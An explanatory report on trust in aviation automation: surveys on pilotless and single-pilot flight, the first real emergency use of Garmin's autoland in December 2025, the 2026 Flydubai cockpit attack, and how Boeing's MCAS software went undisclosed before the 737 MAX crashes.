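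Another experiment found more trust in autopilots. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, asked people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and to rate their trust in the masks and in four unrelated devices, including the autopilot. In a control version where the masks worked properly, trust was high for every device. The two findings are compatible, since a person can trust the autopilot on an ordinary flight and still want a human to land in fog.

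### Aircraft with no pilot at all

Stephen Rice and Scott Winter, aviation psychology researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, have mostly studied airliners with nobody in the cockpit. In one study, described by the news site PsyPost, they and their colleague Rian Mehta surveyed more than 400 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants considered flights with different combinations of pilots and were least comfortable with a fully autonomous aircraft. Americans were much less willing than Indians to fly in one.

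In *How Nationality, Weather, Wind, and Distance Affect Consumer Willingness to Fly*, a study from the same group, Ragbir, Baugh and colleagues (2018) had 161 American and 137 Indian volunteers rate an autonomous aircraft under 12 conditions. The design allows willingness to fly to depend on the flight as well as the passenger. Volunteer samples can show how answers change between conditions, but they are a poor guide to what share of a country's people would board.

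The group measures willingness with questionnaires. Rice and colleagues (2020) developed a standard scale for passengers and another for pilots, and noted that willingness to use new technology depends heavily on emotion. Earlier studies had found that many people would refuse but a significant share would not, so Rice, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *What factors predict the type of person who is willing to fly*, looked for traits that could identify the likely first customers.

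Banks and companies have run larger surveys. The best known is from the investment bank UBS, which estimated that pilotless flight could save $35 billion a year (Nusca, 2017, *1 in 2 People Say They Won’t Fly In a Fully Automated Aircraft*). Digital Trends reported more details. Matt Vance, a researcher at St. Louis University, ran a survey that included readers of the aviation news site AVweb, which published the results as *Research*. ANSYS, which sells engineering software, also asked about self-flying aircraft, according to AirlineRatings' *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft*.

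| Survey | Who answered | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 8,000 people | Would most likely refuse to board, even for a lower fare | 54% |
| UBS | The same people | Would be happy to fly | 17% |
| Vance | 1,506 people | More than 50% likely to board | 44% |
| Vance | 355 AVweb readers among them | More than 50% likely to board | 36% |
| ANSYS | People aged 18 to 24 | Willing to fly | Over 80% |
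| ANSYS | People aged 65 or older | Willing to fly | 45% |

Much of the spread probably comes from how the questions were worded. "Happy to fly" is a stricter test than "more likely than not", and 29% of the UBS sample fell between willingness and refusal. Nusca's headline changed "most likely refuse" to "won't". Answers also varied by country, with 27% of Americans in the UBS survey willing, against 13% of French and German respondents. This is compatible with the finding that Americans are less willing than Indians, since whether Americans seem reluctant depends on which country they are compared with.

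According to AVweb's *Behind The Unmanned Airliner Research Study*, Vance wrote 16 versions of a story about a pilotless flight, each with eight factors set at a favourable or unfavourable level. Covering every combination would have taken 256 stories. Sixteen well-chosen ones are enough to estimate the separate effect of each factor, but not most of the ways the factors combine. AVweb's readers were less willing to board than the other respondents, although they presumably know more about aircraft. Knowledge may make people more aware of what can go wrong, and some of these readers may fly for a living.

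### Two surveys about AI in aviation

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025), published by the European regulator EASA that September, reports a survey of 231 aviation professionals whose work involved AI or was affected by it. It did not survey passengers. Most respondents had more than ten years' experience, and about 80% were men. They rated eight imagined uses of AI for comfort, trust and acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7, and the overall average was 4.4. Berlenga treated 3.5 as the midpoint, but the midpoint of that scale is 4, so the professionals were closer to neutral than her summary suggests.

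One of the eight uses resembles autoland. A system trained on earlier flights would estimate during the approach how likely the crew were to have to abandon the landing. If the likelihood passed a threshold, the system would sound a warning and start the go-around itself, though the pilots could override it. About 60% of those who answered were at least a little comfortable with this. Half would accept it, 34% would not, and the rest had no opinion. Among those who would not, the most common request was for assurance of human oversight, and many asked who would be accountable. One objected that replacing a human with an AI breaks the principle of redundancy between two identical systems. Another expected the system to order go-arounds that a pilot would sensibly avoid.

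Of the 231 professionals, 171 rejected at least one of the eight uses. Berlenga's summary calls this two-thirds, but it is 74%. The measure sets a low bar for opposition, because it counts someone who rejected one use the same as someone who rejected all eight. EASA said it would follow up with a survey of the general public.

In *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025) surveyed the public about air traffic control and driving, not autopilots. Their main sample was 988 British residents, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person read about one of three arrangements: the AI only supplied information, acted under human supervision, or controlled everything. They then rated the human and the AI from 1 to 10.

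In one study, people rated their trust in human air traffic controllers at about 8.8 and their trust in AI about 2.5 points lower. The gap was smaller for driving, where human drivers scored 7.7 and AI 1.8 points lower. On average, people also blamed AI slightly more than humans for a failure, but when a human was supervising the AI and failed to step in, they blamed the human more. Crews also supervise autoland, so passengers might blame the crew for a failed automatic landing, although nobody in the study was asked about one.

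Mei and colleagues also asked how much people would still trust a human or an AI after the cause of a failure had been fixed. Trust in human air traffic controllers fell by about 1.5 points and trust in AI controllers by about 1.3. They write at one point that AI lost more trust, but their own figures for air traffic control show the opposite. Even after the failure, people trusted the human controller more than they had trusted the AI before it.

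A smaller sample of 301 people rated their awareness of AI in driving at 5.7 out of 10 on average, and in air traffic control at about 3. Before they would travel under an AI controller, they wanted it to prevent roughly three-quarters of the incidents that average human controllers cause. One of the researchers works for NATS, the main British air traffic control company, which also helped to fund the project. NATS has an interest in the results, though they did not favour its plans for AI.

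### What imagined flights can show

Everyone in these studies was reacting to a description, while the public continues to fly. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *New CAA data suggests 2026 will be another year of growth* (2026) reported that 62% of consumers surveyed had flown in the previous year and 31% planned to fly more in 2026. Satisfaction was 88%, the highest since the survey began in 2016.

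According to slides from the National Academies in the United States, trust is an attitude and dependence is a behaviour, and the correlation between them is often low. People use machines they distrust when they are overworked or their employer insists, and they ignore machines they trust when they enjoy doing the job themselves. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap between subjective and objective measures in a driving simulator.

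Passengers have less choice than most operators. A ticket combines a route, a time and a price, and no airline offers the same flight with a guarantee that a human will land it. People keep buying tickets, so whatever discomfort they feel is not strong enough to stop them from flying. But these sales are not evidence that people approve of autoland, because hardly anyone thinks about it when buying a ticket.

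The experiments have the opposite weakness. They make people think about the autopilot, perhaps for the first time, and record their reactions before anyone has explained how it works or how often it fails. This is a reasonable way to predict how people will respond to a cockpit announcement or a headline, but a poor way to predict bookings. An airline could make a better prediction by telling some passengers before departure that fog will require an automatic landing, letting them change flights free of charge, and counting how many do. For pilotless airliners, researchers have no passenger behaviour to compare with the answers.

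### One pilot instead of two

Aircraft manufacturers have raised with regulators the nearer-term possibility of leaving one pilot alone at the controls. In "extended minimum-crew operations", or eMCO, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other slept. Full single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight. European rules currently require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

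The manufacturers argue that existing automation can handle long stretches of cruise, and that better cockpits, new procedures, help from the ground and devices that detect a pilot's collapse could make up for the absence of a second pilot. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turn, and eMCO would reduce the number needed. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to determine whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines literature reviews, interviews, a survey and two sets of simulator trials.

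Much of the difficulty concerned the sleeping pilot. Crews may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. An eMCO rest would last 120 to 150 minutes, and earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. In an emergency, the pilot at the controls would have to manage alone for that time or accept help from someone half awake. Most pilots in one simulator trial found it hard to keep to the waiting period and thought it unrealistic for a captain to sit by during an emergency. The other trial did not find that grogginess worsened crews' performance, but few pilots took part, and the resting pilot in its engine-fire test was already awake and in the cockpit.

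The second pilot also notices when the first is ill or makes a mistake. A simulation study suggested that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to detect that a pilot is incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no sensors that could do this as reliably, and expected pilots to resist being monitored so closely. In one trial, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot came back. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, which is about as long as the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in.

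The researchers doubted that eMCO would save money, because it would require new automation, procedures and training, and they did not expect regulators to relax the limits on pilots' working hours. Their doubt is hard to reconcile with the manufacturers' aim of using fewer pilots on long flights, though an airline might reach a different conclusion if those limits changed.

AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes EASA's conclusion that, with present cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that flying with one pilot is more dangerous than flying with two by a known amount. Rutten and colleagues could not assess several systems the manufacturers intended to rely on, because the manufacturers had not given them the details. But since the manufacturers are proposing the change, it is reasonable to expect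 them to supply the evidence.

Both sides left the question open. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), Airbus said that for the foreseeable future safety meant having "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command", which does not specify a second pilot. EASA said that full single-pilot operations were not foreseeable in the next decade. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reported that the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, welcomed the research as support for its concerns but cautioned that it was "not a final verdict".

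European rulemaking has effectively stopped, but in September 2026 the American regulator, the FAA, withdrew exemptions that had let some older Cessna Citation business jets fly with a single pilot. The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The exemptions were 40 years old and covered about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). By late October the head of the FAA was open to restoring single-pilot flying in these jets through approved modifications to the aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). Small business jets are very different from airliners, but the noncompliance is relevant to eMCO, which would also depend on crews following special conditions when no colleague is watching.

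On 6 December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined "Safety Starts with 2", a campaign led by IFALPA and the American pilots' union ALPA. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Sara Nelson, who heads its aviation section, called the manufacturers' proposals cost-cutting "dressed up as progress". Pilots' unions also have jobs to protect, but the EASA research supports their main safety arguments: two pilots check each other's work, share the workload in an emergency, and one can take over if the other falls ill.

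ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, said that passengers "won't accept" losing the second pilot. The evidence for that is thin, because the UBS, Vance and ANSYS surveys asked about aircraft that fly themselves. Someone who would refuse to board one might not object to a pilot flying alone over the Atlantic while a colleague sleeps nearby.

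## The emergency system that landed an aircraft in December 2025

Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, sells an emergency autoland system for some small aircraft. The system chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops without a pilot. The FAA first certified it in May 2020 for the Piper M600, a six-seat propeller aircraft that usually has only one pilot. Garmin designed it for emergencies in which that pilot collapses and nobody else aboard can fly.

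### How the system works

According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a pilot or passenger can start the system by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure. Loss of pressure is a trigger because people short of oxygen become confused and then unconscious, often without noticing. In 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 flew on autopilot to Greece with its pilots unconscious until it ran out of fuel, and all 121 people aboard died.

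Once active, the system looks for a runway that is long enough, within range of the remaining fuel, and served by a satellite-guided approach. It considers distance, wind and weather reports received in flight, and uses a stored terrain map to plan a route clear of high ground. Garmin has disclosed these factors but does not seem to have published how the system weights them. The weighting could matter a great deal, because a pilot in cardiac arrest needs the nearest hospital, while the passengers might be safer with a longer runway further away.

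A synthetic voice broadcasts on the international emergency frequency and the airport's own, giving the aircraft's position, chosen runway and minutes to landing. Passengers learn from screens and spoken messages what is happening and how to speak to a controller. Near the airport, the system lowers the flaps and landing gear. After touchdown, it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines so that rescuers can approach safely, as a flight school explains in bristol.gs' *Autoland in Practice*.

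A pilot can take back control at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button. The machine therefore acts under a human override, as autoland in an airliner does, but it covers many more of the choices:

| Choice or task | Emergency autoland | Autoland in an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to land now | System, or whoever presses the button | Crew |
| Airport and runway | System | Crew |
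| Route around weather and high ground | System | Crew, with controllers |
| Talking to controllers | System broadcasts, but cannot converse | Crew |
| Flaps and landing gear | System | Crew |
| Final approach and touchdown | System | System |
| Shutting down the engines | System | Crew |

Dennis Hooijenga, an airline pilot, told the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag that setting up an automatic landing in an airliner takes about ten actions. An untrained passenger would need someone to explain each one by radio.

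### Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. A workshop had fitted the Garmin equipment earlier that year, the first installation on a B200 since the modification was approved. Most of what is known about events on board comes from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation.

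The aircraft was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. Garmin's emergency descent mode, which takes the aircraft down to breathable air, and its autoland function then engaged automatically. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

At one point the synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation", gave the aircraft's position as two miles south of the airport, and said it would land on runway 30 Right in 19 minutes. The aircraft was almost over the airport but presumably still had a lot of height to lose, and it flew a wide circle to the southeast before lining up. The tower controller treated it as an aircraft without a radio, but cleared it to land on any runway and gave the wind in case somebody aboard could hear. Other pilots had to wait, and the controller told one of them that the airport was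 closed and might stay closed for some time. The King Air landed at about 2:20 p.m., and nobody was hurt.

The pilots could have disconnected the system at any point. Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said they left it on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, they did not know why the pressure had failed, and the system was "binary (all-or-nothing)". They could not let it help fly the aircraft and still choose the airport or handle the radio themselves. He said they monitored it throughout and were ready to take over.

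This explanation is reasonable, because taking over would have given two people in oxygen masks several extra jobs at once, and the system was working. But the operator has an interest in making its crew's choice look like good judgement, and nobody appears to have published an interview with the pilots or a cockpit recording. Some outside evidence supports the claim that the pilots were conscious. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just taken off from the same airport, told AIN that he heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of pressure. After a couple of calls, he did not hear the voice again.

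The flight showed that the system could bring an aircraft down, line it up with the runway, land it and stop it in a real emergency. It was a weaker test of how the system chooses an airport, because the crew was already heading to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)*.

### How a false message became news

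The announcement of "pilot incapacitation" was wrong. The system responds to a button, to inactivity or to cabin pressure. Because it cannot examine a pilot, it can barely distinguish conscious pilots who deliberately leave it alone from unconscious ones.

According to King Air Magazine, other pilots had noticed the emergency, and news of it spread quickly on social media. Early reports repeated the announcement as fact. The local television station KOAA, in *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated tech* (2025), said that the pilot had been incapacitated minutes into the flight, as did the trade publication AVweb in *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*. The operator then denied this and blamed the automated messages, AVweb reported in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. The German technology site heise online also updated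 its account, *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*.

A neutral message such as "emergency autoland active" would have been true whatever the pilots' condition. Garmin's wording can be defended, though, because controllers who hear it know to expect no reply and to send an ambulance, and assuming the worst is usually the safer mistake. The wording did little harm here, causing some wrong headlines and perhaps a larger emergency response than the crew needed.

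Reporters mainly wanted to know what had happened to the pilots and why the system had started. National coverage, such as ABC News's *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025), focused on the first use of the technology in an emergency. Pilots speculated online about the cause. Hardly anyone appears to have asked how the system ranks airports, how often the regulator expects it to fail, or who decided that it should report a medical condition it cannot detect.

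Official investigators have added little. The FAA said it was investigating but declined to give details, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. The headline was premature about the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents and had said only that it was deciding whether to investigate this event. Neither agency seems to have published findings since. American rules do not treat a landing without serious injury or substantial damage as an accident, so the NTSB may never produce a report. In that case, the main public account of the system's first emergency will remain that of the company whose pilots were on board.

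The NTSB has reported on a flight much closer to the emergency Garmin designed the system for. In 2024, the pilot of another King Air, a C90A, had a fatal cardiac arrest in flight, and a passenger landed the aircraft safely (AIN's *NTSB*, 2026).

### What one activation can prove

By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft carried emergency autoland, and the December 2025 flight was still its only recorded activation in a real emergency. In September 2026 the American and European regulators approved it for another aircraft, the single-engine PC-12 Pro made by the Swiss company Pilatus (Daleo, 2026, *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro*). The trade press covered the approval as product news, as in Ryan's (2026) *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*.

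The Blackhawk Group, which coordinated the King Air installation, said after the landing that this level of autonomy was "operational and proven". It was operational, but one success proves very little about reliability. A system that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have a 5% chance of working the first time. The flight therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system succeeds more than 5% of the time.

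Showing that the system fails less than once in 100 emergency landings would take about 300 landings without a failure. There has been one emergency landing in a little over six years, and at that rate 300 would take nearly 2,000 years. More aircraft will shorten that time, but for now the case for the system depends on Garmin's tests and the regulators' review of them, much as the case for autoland in the Trident depended on calculation.

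The required standard is also lower. The British target of one accident in ten million landings suited airliners because their crews could divert instead. When the only pilot is unconscious, the alternative is usually a crash or a landing by a passenger, so a system that worked nine times in ten would be well worth having. It would be much harder to justify if it often took over from healthy pilots, or if pilots came to rely on it in conditions they should have avoided.

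The December flight fits neither case neatly. The pilots were conscious and had oxygen, and they might well have landed safely themselves. AvBrief's headline credited autoland with saving the aircraft, but the published evidence is not enough to establish that.

### The attack on a Flydubai flight

Nine months later, a much more violent emergency made people ask whether airliners should have a similar system. On 30 September 2026, Flydubai flight 1073 was flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv with more than 170 people aboard. According to Reuters' *Explainer-What do we know about flydubai flight 1073?* (2026), the captain and Israeli and Saudi officials said that the copilot had attacked and wounded the captain. The Boeing 737 turned sharply over Saudi Arabia and dived twice. In the steeper dive, it fell more than 16,000 feet in just over 30 seconds. The captain said he had managed to open the cockpit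 door while lying wounded on the floor. Passengers overpowered the copilot, and one of them said he had steadied the aircraft using what he had learned from a television programme about air crashes. The aircraft landed at Tabuk, in Saudi Arabia.

It was unclear at first who had landed the plane, and the news agency AP was still asking on 4 October in *Who are the mystery men who stepped in* (2026). The Dutch programme EenVandaag credited the landing to two pilots who happened to be aboard (*Zelf veilig een vliegtuig landen in noodsituatie?*, 2026). Gulf News reported that investigators in the United Arab Emirates had described a pilot's part in stopping the attack (Pavithran, *flydubai incident*).

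Some coverage, including AFP's *How airlines try to make sure pilots are safe to fly* (2026), was about people, but the question of automation came up the same day. In Russia, the flight safety specialist Andrei Patrakov said that an autopilot could not fully replace two pilots who were unable to fly, as Соколова (2026) reported in *Автопилот не заменит экипаж, эксперт разобрал инцидент с рейсом Flydubai*. *Эксперт допустил внедрение автоматической посадки самолета* (2026), from the Russian business agency ПРАЙМ, reported that another expert thought a system might be created in future to land an aircraft when its crew could not. Small aircraft had already been flying with such a system for six years.

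EenVandaag asked Dutch pilots whether an untrained person could land an airliner, citing a 2023 YouGov poll in which about half of American men and 20% of women thought they could. Ruud Stegers, who chairs the Dutch pilots' union, said an untrained person had no chance of landing one by hand but might manage an automatic landing with good instructions by radio. He saw having two pilots as the main protection. Hooijenga placed more hope in equipping airliners with the single emergency button found in small aircraft.

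Such a button could have helped at Tabuk if nobody aboard had known how to fly, but only once the copilot was out of his seat. Garmin designed its system for when pilots are absent or helpless, and anyone at the controls can switch it off with one press. This lets a healthy pilot override the system when it is wrong, but it would also let a pilot who wanted to crash cancel the emergency landing.

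In *让 AI 开飞机如何*, 槽边往事 (2026), a Chinese columnist who had worked in aviation, suggested going further. AI could monitor an airliner's heading, height and attitude, block dangerous manoeuvres and, if necessary, take over and divert. The column pointed out that Airbus computers already block some commands. On an A320, they normally limit the nose to 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down. Those limits would not stop someone from deliberately crashing the aircraft in a gradual descent. In 2015 a Germanwings copilot crashed an A320 into the Alps, killing all 150 people aboard, by setting the autopilot to descend while the captain was locked out of the cockpit.

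The column also gave the other side of the argument. A person caused the emergency on the Flydubai aircraft, but people also ended it by opening a door, restraining an attacker and flying to an airport. A computer that could overrule everyone in the cockpit would have to recognise an attack without mistaking an unusual but necessary manoeuvre for one.

In early October the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing planned a system to protect its aircraft from both accidental and deliberate crashes, according to ПРАЙМ's *WSJ* (2026). To stop a deliberate crash, the system would have to keep flying when a pilot ordered it to stop, which emergency autoland does not have the authority to do.

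## The Boeing 737 MAX and the software its pilots had not been told about

The Boeing 737 MAX, which airlines began flying in May 2017, had flight control software that could push the plane's nose down while its pilots were trying to raise it. Boeing left this software, called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), out of the pilots' manuals. False sensor readings activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

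### Why Boeing added it

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month congressional investigation, describes how the company put larger engines on the 737 instead. The 737 sits low because it dates from 1967, when passengers boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags by hand. The previous model's engines cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with at least 29 on Boeing's 757. To fit the larger engines, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

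This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift, or stalls. On the MAX, adding thrust at a high angle pitched the nose up further. In one certification manoeuvre, pilots pulling back on the control column also felt its resistance slacken, although FAA rules require a smooth transition. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, and it then chose software.

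MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots use the control column to move the elevators, which are hinged panels on the stabilizer's rear edge. Tilting the whole stabilizer, which is called trimming, can overpower the elevators.

### How one sensor could set it off

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety investigators, sets out how the original version worked:

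1. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, using the sensor on its own side. The computers took turns from flight to flight.
2. MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle passed a threshold, it tilted the stabilizer to lower the nose. The threshold depended on the aircraft's speed, and the size of the movement on both speed and angle.
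3. Once the angle fell far enough, MCAS returned the stabilizer to where it had been.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control column. MCAS then reset after five seconds and, if the measured angle was still high, acted again.

If the reading was correct, lowering the nose reduced the angle and the third step ended the episode. But if a faulty sensor kept reporting a high angle, MCAS lowered the nose again each time the pilots corrected it. The designers assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft all the way back each time. A pilot who stopped short would start the next round with the aircraft already trimmed too far nose-down.

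On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted any electric trim that was lowering the nose. Boeing suspended this protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work against a pilot's pull. Pulling back, the natural reaction to a dropping nose, therefore no longer stopped the stabilizer. Pilots could stop MCAS for good by flipping two "stabilizer trim cutout" switches, which removed electrical power from the trim, and then trimming by hand. Extending the flaps would also have stopped MCAS, but a pilot who had never heard of it had no reason to try that.

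MCAS did not compare the readings of the two sensors. The autothrottle of the 737 that crashed at Amsterdam in 2009 had a similar weakness.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with a refurbished one that read 21 degrees too high. The installation test did not detect the error. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they continued safely to Jakarta.

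The captain reported several faults afterwards but did not mention the switches or the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The stick shaker had been running throughout the flight. According to KNKT, engineers could have fixed the fault only by following the maintenance tasks for a disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors. The alert that should have warned of such a disagreement did not work. The House committee found that the alert did not work on most of the MAX fleet, and that Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning this.

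The next morning a new crew took off from Jakarta with 189 people aboard. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. About two minutes later, when the flaps were fully up, the stabilizer automatically moved nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. Extending them disabled MCAS, though the crew could not have known it. They later retracted the flaps without any recorded discussion, and MCAS activated the same second the flaps were fully up.

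KNKT's timeline records 17 MCAS activations over roughly the next four minutes, about one every 16 seconds. The captain kept trimming the nose back up. At one point MCAS moved the trim from 6.2 units to 4.7 in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds to restore it. Meanwhile the first officer was reading out the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the controller issued five new headings. The crew did not recognise that the stabilizer was moving on its own. Recognising this would have pointed them to the cutout switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off.

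The crew of the previous day's flight stopped MCAS without knowing what it was. But they had a third pilot with no other job to do, so their success is poor evidence that two pilots should have managed it.

### How MCAS was left out of the manuals

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. The FAA grades training for such a switch, called "differences training," from Level A, which can consist of reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full simulator or an aircraft. Boeing aimed for Level B training, such as lectures or a computer course, lasting no more than 16 hours.

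In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how MCAS might affect that goal. The company's records of the discussion, which the House committee obtained, state the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". An email summarising the meeting warned that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name MCAS inside Boeing but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabilizer. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

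On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer more at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had told the agency that the system operated only far outside normal flight, and the officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

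Boeing denied hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its staff had mentioned the system by name to regulators and customers over many years and had described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS and that the system was technically part of speed trim. But a joint review by aviation authorities found that the information had reached separate groups in fragments, which made the system's implications hard to recognise.

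Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the manuals by saying that pilots needed information for flying the aircraft, not details of its systems. That principle is reasonable in general but does not suit MCAS, because Boeing was relying on pilots to correct the system if it malfunctioned. KNKT observed that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for ordinary speed trim, although MCAS moves the stabilizer faster.

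The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, often in harsh language, but its account of the manuals rests mainly on Boeing's own emails and records. The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to speed trim, and that the FAA therefore had not examined it closely.

### A test pilot's ten seconds

Boeing's assessment of the hazard depended on how quickly pilots would react. Federal guidance assumes they will respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic" because the aircraft gained too much speed to recover.

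On the fatal Lion Air flight, the first ten-second movement shifted the trim by 2.3 units. At that rate, a pilot who reacted after four seconds would have had about 0.9 units to undo.

According to Boeing's records, pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, so the slow reaction was an exception. But a test pilot assessing MCAS in a simulator presumably knew about the system and was expecting trouble. An airline pilot facing several alarms at once would have neither advantage. Boeing mentioned the slow reaction in successive versions of an internal document from 2015 to 2018 but did not tell the FAA about it, because no rule required it to.

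Engineers raised other warnings. In December 2015 one of Boeing's authorised representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot fought MCAS and the aircraft ended up badly out of trim, which is roughly what happened on both fatal flights. According to the House committee, Boeing did not analyse single or multiple failures of MCAS after making it more powerful.

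Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. The knowledge was unevenly spread even within Boeing:

| Fact about MCAS | Inside Boeing | FAA | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| It existed | Known from 2012 | Told, largely as part of speed trim | Not in manuals; Boeing's message to airlines explained it on 10 November 2018 |
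| A test pilot took over 10 seconds to react | Recorded in November 2012 | Boeing did not report it | Boeing did not report it |
| It relied on one sensor | An employee raised the risk in December 2015 | Not clear from certification documents | Not in manuals |
| It had become more powerful at low speed | Managers approved this in March 2016 | Officials who approved the manual change learned after the first crash | Not in manuals |

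### From the first crash to the grounding

Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing explained the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked for more information. In January 2019, Boeing was still telling the FAA that it had valid reasons for leaving MCAS out of training manuals.

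On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people aboard. The aircraft had no known technical problems, but after take-off its left angle-of-attack sensor began to give false readings. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight.

Airlines had known of MCAS for four months when the second MAX crashed, so disclosing its existence was not enough to prevent the crash. The software still depended on one sensor and could still act repeatedly. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

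### Blaming the crews

After the crashes, some people blamed the pilots and their airlines. Lion Air was easy to blame because it had a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. But Flight 610's captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, and its first officer had more than 4,200. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the captain had over 5,500 hours on 737s and the first officer only 207. The captain had reportedly not trained in the airline's MAX simulator.

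Dan Carey, president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress in June 2019 that it was "presumptuous and not supported by fact" to claim that American-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the same hearing that designers should not leave traps for pilots to overcome.

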